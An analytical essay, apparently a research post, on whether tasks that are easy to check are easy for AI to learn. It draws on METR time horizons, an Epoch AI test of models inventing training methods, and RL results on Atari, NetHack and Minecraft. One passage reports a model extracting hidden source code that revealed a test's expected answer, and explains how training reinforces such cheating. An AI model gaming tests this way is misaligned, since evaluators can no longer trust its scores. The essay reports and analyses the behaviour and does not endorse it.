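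METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon.

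A yes-or-no result carries the most information when the pass rate is 50%. The horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, therefore shows roughly how long a training task can be while its results still carry close to the maximum information. That length has grown quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Ord's argument.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that developers need 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much when it answers. He expected such increases to become impractical soon. He also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require about a million times as much computing for reinforcement learning. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that the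 data behind these estimates are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, based a forecast on a similar concern. It calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

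A rising horizon shows that models have become better at long tasks, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, or how long the training tasks were. A model could reach a horizon of one week without ever earning a reward on a week-long task. The measure centres on tasks that models complete about half of the time, so it gives little information about tasks they complete once in a thousand attempts.

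The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people's times typically differ.

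Equal steps in human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

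Cheating complicates both measurement and training. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR counted attempts in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Cheating is more dangerous when honest success is rare. If an agent succeeds honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats successfully in 1%, about ten of every eleven rewards go to cheating, so training will mostly reinforce it.

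Time horizons measured on test tasks may also overstate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the lengths of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-based estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion.

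METR's update also included work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Verifier's law predicts weakness on work that is hard to check, so this failure is not evidence that rare success is the obstacle.

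### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Inventing a new training method is a long task with a numerical score at the end. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent one that would beat a strong existing method, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

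*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But the model's method made training much slower, and comparing scores after similar training times reduced the figure to 15%. The full report (Owen, 2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the summary counts as no improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. This was easier than finding one of the rare real improvements. The score was objective but noisy, so the test did not fully meet Wei's fourth condition.

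The models evidently had trouble both coming up with the idea in the SDPO paper and making it work, so the rarity of success doesn't fully explain the result. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its score, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text. The test covers one invention, so it can't show how often a model would succeed over many attempts.

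Agents did much better at another research task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train deception and nine other faults out of a model. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents could use the benchmark scores to improve their next method. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours.

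Both projects scored methods automatically. But agents in the second project had quick feedback, could search the literature, and could accumulate small improvements on faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Epoch AI's test required an improvement as large as one particular breakthrough. The projects also used different models and goals, so comparing them does not isolate the cause of their different results. It does show that automatic scoring alone does little to predict whether agents will succeed at a research task.

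### What a forecaster should ask

A rough estimate of the cost of learning a long task is

cost ≈ k × c / p

where k is the number of successes the learner needs, c is the cost of one attempt and p is the pass rate. Fast and cheap checking can lower c, but when an agent has to work for ten hours before a one-second check, it hardly matters. The pass rate can vary by a factor of thousands between two tasks with equally good checks.

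A forecaster therefore needs to know how often today's models complete the task, which can't be determined from a published score of zero. An agent that has failed 100 times in a row could have a true pass rate of about 3% or one in a billion. Training would be affordable at the first rate but not at the second. More attempts and success rates for each stage of the task would help distinguish between these cases.

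The current success rate matters less if it is rising for reasons other than training on the task. If each new model doubles the length of task agents can handle, a task that is out of reach today may become trainable within a year, even if nobody trains on it before then. The forecast may also depend on whether a program can check the stages separately, whether an agent can resume from a saved point after a mistake, and whether shorter versions of the task use the same skills.

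A developer could test whether rare success is what limits training on long tasks. The developer would take tasks of similar length with equally fast and reliable checks, group them by the model's pass rate before training, and give each group the same training budget. If tasks that start at 10% improve and tasks that start at 0.01% do not, the check can't explain the difference. The developer could then raise the second group's pass rate with a few demonstrations or hints and train again with the same check. If those tasks now improve too, and the demonstrations alone don't account for the gain, rare success was holding them back.

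The first half of this pattern appeared on short problems in the physics experiment with Qwen3-8B. Nobody has published such a comparison for tasks that take days. For people outside the labs, the closest sign of the pattern would be a time horizon on checkable tasks that stops growing while spending on reinforcement learning keeps rising. If tasks that start at a 0.01% success rate cost about as much to improve as those that start at 10%, rare success would not limit progress much.

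## What supplied the first success in each case, and which versions of the claim survive

Nobody has measured how much rare success holds back training on tasks that take days, but the games have a longer record of results. In the table below, a strong result means beating the average human score on Atari, winning NetHack, finding diamonds in Minecraft about as often as skilled players do, killing Minecraft's Ender Dragon, or scoring above 60% on ARC-AGI-3.

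| Task | What the program checks | How rare reward is at first | Benchmark | First strong result | What supplied the first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | points | random play soon scores | 2013 | by 2015 | random actions |
| Montezuma's Revenge | points | one reward in about half a million random steps | 2013 | 2018 | novelty bonuses; in other projects, demonstrations or state restoring |
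| Pitfall | points | penalties first, treasure hundreds of actions later | 2013 | 2018 with a demonstration, 2020 with neither demonstrations nor saved states | demonstration, state restoring or novelty bonuses |
| NetHack | a win | no win in over 500,000 competition games | 2020 | 2015 for a hand-written bot, 2026 for a language model | hand-written code; pretrained knowledge |
| Minecraft diamond | a diamond in the inventory | none in three years under the main competition rules | 2019 | 2022 | imitation of videos, then milestone rewards |
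| Ender Dragon | the dragon's death | one success, at the very end of a long game | 2022 | 2026 | pretrained knowledge and a library of commands |
| ARC-AGI-3 | completed levels | random play wins most levels at most once in 10,000 tries | March 2026 | September 2026 | a pretrained model that works out rules |

None of these first successes came from a better check on the final goal. Minecraft's milestone rewards come closest, since they add checks along the way, but OpenAI's agent that started from random weights was trained with the same rewards and hardly ever collected a log. In the Ender Dragon run, Faldor and colleagues found that none of the agents' programs fetched anything from the internet, so most of the agents' knowledge of the game probably came from the model's training.

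The games' rewards also caused different problems for learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, an untrained agent gets no information from the score, but more attempts eventually help. In Pitfall, more attempts can make things worse, because the agent learns from early penalties to stand still. In NetHack, even a beginner scores points, but a player can collect them without getting closer to winning. Minecraft's milestones are more useful because nearly every route to a diamond passes through them.

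NetHack's score also became a worse guide as players improved. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, concludes more generally that no fixed reward function stays effective as the model trained on it becomes more capable. That seems too strong when the reward is for winning NetHack or completing a Lean proof, but it fits proxy scores well.

### A wider sample of games

These games became famous because they were hard, so they can't show how often checkable tasks resist training. Wei's popular benchmarks have nearly the opposite bias, since people tend to choose tasks that are easy to check. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses a less selective sample of 155 small environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from a set of computer-generated games and 33 grid puzzles. In all of them,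 a program rewarded the agent. PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, found the best possible policy within 5 million steps in 95 environments but not in the other 60.

Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a property that would predict which environments PPO could solve. For each action, they calculated the average total reward of a player who takes that action and then plays at random until the end. Always picking the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 environments, and PPO succeeded in 80 of them (77%). PPO succeeded in 15 of the 51 environments where this rule was not optimal (29%).

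This helps explain both Atari games. In Pitfall, running and then playing at random mostly leads to penalties, so standing still gets the higher value even though an expert would run. In Montezuma's Revenge, all the opening moves have values of almost zero, and telling them apart takes a huge number of random games.

To put a number on this, Laidlaw and colleagues imagine a planner that tries every sequence of k actions and plays m random games after each one. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, choosing every move of an episode this way takes roughly

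T² × A^k × m = T² × A^H steps, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that works. For example, the planner might look one action ahead in a game with 18 actions and 100 steps. If 324 random games per action are enough to find the best move, H is 3 and the planner needs about 58 million steps. If reward is so rare that the planner needs 1.9 million random games per action, H is 6 and it needs about 340 billion steps.

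Estimates based on H matched the performance of PPO and DQN better than earlier theories did. They also predicted when extra rewards or a pretrained policy would help. The environments lasted at most 200 steps and had no random events, so that the researchers could list every possible situation, which nobody could do for NetHack. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the explanation to games with random events.

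### Eventually, sooner, or in proportion

Verifier's law can mean that AI will eventually solve every task that is easy to check and possible to solve. The games support this version, since AI has beaten all of them. It beat NetHack and the Ender Dragon within about 15 months of Wei's essay, which is a success for his forecast. But a claim with no deadline is hard to prove wrong, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task needs more time. Wei's forecast for the "next few years" is more useful because it can be proved wrong.

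Wei's law holds that AI will solve checkable tasks and that these tasks are easy to train on. The NetHack and Minecraft wins also fit the first half better than the second. GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini team solved their games, but the people who ran them did not train them on the final win.

A stronger version of the claim is that AI solves checkable tasks sooner than other tasks. This is reasonable as a tendency, but not as a strict rule. AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, while in autumn 2026 METR's researchers still found no use for the tests of AI that models had designed for them. But ChatGPT could write a passable essay at the end of 2022, nearly four years before a language model won NetHack, even though a win is far easier to check than an essay. The model could learn to write by imitating text, which gave it something to learn from at every word.

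The strictest version of the claim is Wei's literal wording, that ease of training is proportional to how verifiable a task is. Wei gives no scale for verifiability, so nobody can test the exact proportion, but two tasks with equally good checks should at least be about equally easy. Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge were not equally easy, and neither were the 155 environments. The two OpenAI agents in Minecraft had the same task, and only the one trained on videos found diamonds.

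*Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post, suggests why the proportion fails. It describes training as a search through possible policies, with a verifier judging the ones the search finds. A better verifier makes each judgment faster or more accurate, but it doesn't make the search more likely to find a good policy unless it can also distinguish slightly better failures from slightly worse ones. The strict reading survives only as the weaker claim that a better check makes training easier for the same learner and the same chance of success.

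### The defence from Wei's own conditions

A defender of the law can reasonably reply that these games never met Wei's conditions. One of Wei's favourite examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. It can look for the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller hexagons. Any valid arrangement, however clumsy, fits inside some hexagon, so the system can compare even two bad attempts by the size of the hexagon each one needs. If this is what Wei's fifth condition, continuous reward, means, Montezuma's Revenge fails it, because nearly everything a beginner does in the game scores zero.

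The other games fail to meet the law's conditions in different ways. Pitfall's score ranks beginners by how well they avoid logs, which has little to do with finding treasure. NetHack's points are a noisy measure of progress toward a win, so they fail the fourth condition. In Minecraft, a reward for the diamond alone is all-or-nothing, and agents did much better when designers added milestones. On this view, the law predicted that these games would be hard for AI, and agents succeeded once people had supplied what was missing.

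However, Wei grants that most benchmarks fail the fifth condition, and AI solved most of them anyway. If an all-or-nothing reward were enough to explain the failures in Minecraft, it should have stopped progress in mathematics too, since a final answer is right or wrong just as a diamond is in the inventory or not. The two cases differ in how often the learner succeeded at the start. Qwen2.5-7B improved quickly on mathematics problems because it already solved about a third of a standard test set on its first try.

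A stricter version of the fifth condition avoids this problem by requiring the score to distinguish between the attempts that the particular learner makes. This is sensible, but the condition then depends on the learner as well as the task and its checker. The same mathematics problem would meet it for one model but not for another.

The words "possible to solve" raise a similar difficulty. The owner of a random 12-character password can enter it, and a login page can check it instantly. But a program making a billion guesses a second would need about 7.5 million years on average to find it, because a wrong guess gives no hint about what to try next. If "possible" means that someone can do it, the password is a counterexample to the law. If it means that today's learning methods can do it, the law is close to the truism that AI will solve what AI can solve.

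Suppose a forecaster in 2015 listed 100 checkable tasks and predicted that AI would learn all of them quickly, and it learned 70. If the forecaster later removes the other 30 as "not really solvable", the record becomes perfect, but the revised claim would not have helped anyone choose between the tasks in 2015. Excluding tasks is legitimate only if someone can identify them in advance.

### Memory, interfaces and effort

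The rarity of success is not the only possible explanation for the delay. Weak memory mattered in some cases. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its notes and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning. NetHack agents also did better with searchable logs. But weak memory can't explain why DQN scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, because reaching the first key requires very little memory. Poor vision is an unlikely cause of that score, because the same network design played Breakout far better than people did.

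Interfaces explain more. Ready-made skills got GPT-5 much deeper into NetHack's dungeon, and DreamerV3's designers had to make blocks break faster before an untrained agent could collect wood. Still, a good interface may not be enough for a weak model. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes a home-made game in which the player has to collect three keys and open three locks. Its developer spent four months improving a harness with a map, a log of past actions and a step that made the model test its own hypotheses. No model finished the game until the developer tried Claude Opus 5. The developer had also changed the harness the night before, so the new model may not be the only reason for the success.

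Poor memory and awkward interfaces also partly explain why success was rare. An agent that forgets where it has been, or needs 60 correct key presses to get a log, is less likely to succeed on each attempt. Fixing either problem raises that chance without changing how success is checked. These problems are an alternative to rare success as an explanation for an agent's failure to improve only when the agent already succeeds often.

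Lack of research effort is a poor explanation for slow progress on Montezuma's Revenge, which DeepMind, OpenAI and Uber all worked on, or on NetHack, whose competition drew hundreds of submissions. Lack of effort could explain more about the Ender Dragon, which few groups attempted before 2026.

Karpathy has since made the labs' effort part of his own account. In an interview published in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he attributed the uneven abilities of language models to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He argued that labs build more training environments for valuable work such as programming, and probably leave out many checkable tasks that are not useful enough. His example was chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. He believes this was largely because someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data to the pretraining set, though he was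 repeating something he had read online.

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, posted an AI-written version of the talk that turns the remark into a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

He did not use the formula in the interview, and its parts overlap. Labs pay attention to programming because it is valuable, for example. But the idea behind the formula improves on his 2025 essay, since chess was just as easy to check before OpenAI added the data.

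Much of the benefit of a lab's attention to a task also comes from making a first success easier to reach. If a model succeeds in 0.01% of attempts, 1,000 attempts give it about a 10% chance of at least one success. Paying for ten times as many attempts raises that chance to 63%, and so does adding data that makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed. No lab could pay for enough attempts to collect a log in Minecraft by pressing random keys with the ordinary controls, so only a better chance on each attempt would help.

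Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on NetHack. If it did, Karpathy's remark explains part of the win, and the model's first successes may have come long before Kenny watched it play.

### The amended claim

These cases fit a version of the law with two separate conditions. AI is easy to train on a task if a program can check success quickly and reliably, and if the learner can initially succeed often enough within its budget to learn from the reward.

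This can fail in both directions, so it is not a truism. DQN did not learn to get the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, although random play would have found it many times, so a reachable reward does not guarantee learning. Agents trained only on a novelty bonus learned to collect keys without any reward for doing so, because the bonus changed their behaviour before the score could. Judging such agents by their low chance of success at the start would be too pessimistic.

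A developer can estimate reachability before training, but must first fix the model, the controls, the exploration method and the number of attempts the agent can make, since changing any of them changes the result. The simplest method is to run the untrained agent many times and count its successes, as Cornelisse did for each of the 67 achievements in Craftax. For a language model, this means sampling many answers to each problem.

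If the agent never succeeds, the developer can measure the stages separately. Suppose a task has four stages, and the agent gets through them in 30%, 10%, 5% and 2% of attempts, each time starting from the end of the stage before. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 0.003%, so seeing 30 complete successes would take about a million full attempts. Seeing 30 at each stage would take only about 2,500 shorter attempts in total. The starting points should come from the agent's own play, because a saved game from an expert might include better equipment than the agent would ever have, which would make the later stages look too easy.

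The developer should also check whether early rewards favor the behavior needed for success. In Pitfall, the developer could have found the problem before any training by comparing the average scores of an agent that runs and one that stands still. Where doing nothing scores higher, the initial success rate is likely to fall as the agent learns, so a single measurement at the start will overestimate later success.

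Small experiments support this kind of forecast. In the puzzle study by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the expected number of groups containing a success predicted which runs would learn. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure separated the environments PPO could solve from most that it could not. The amended claim would be wrong if learners with equally good checks and the same budget improved as fast from a very low starting success rate as from a high one.

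Any such estimate should include the model's name, because a task that one model has no realistic chance of learning may be easy for its successor to learn.
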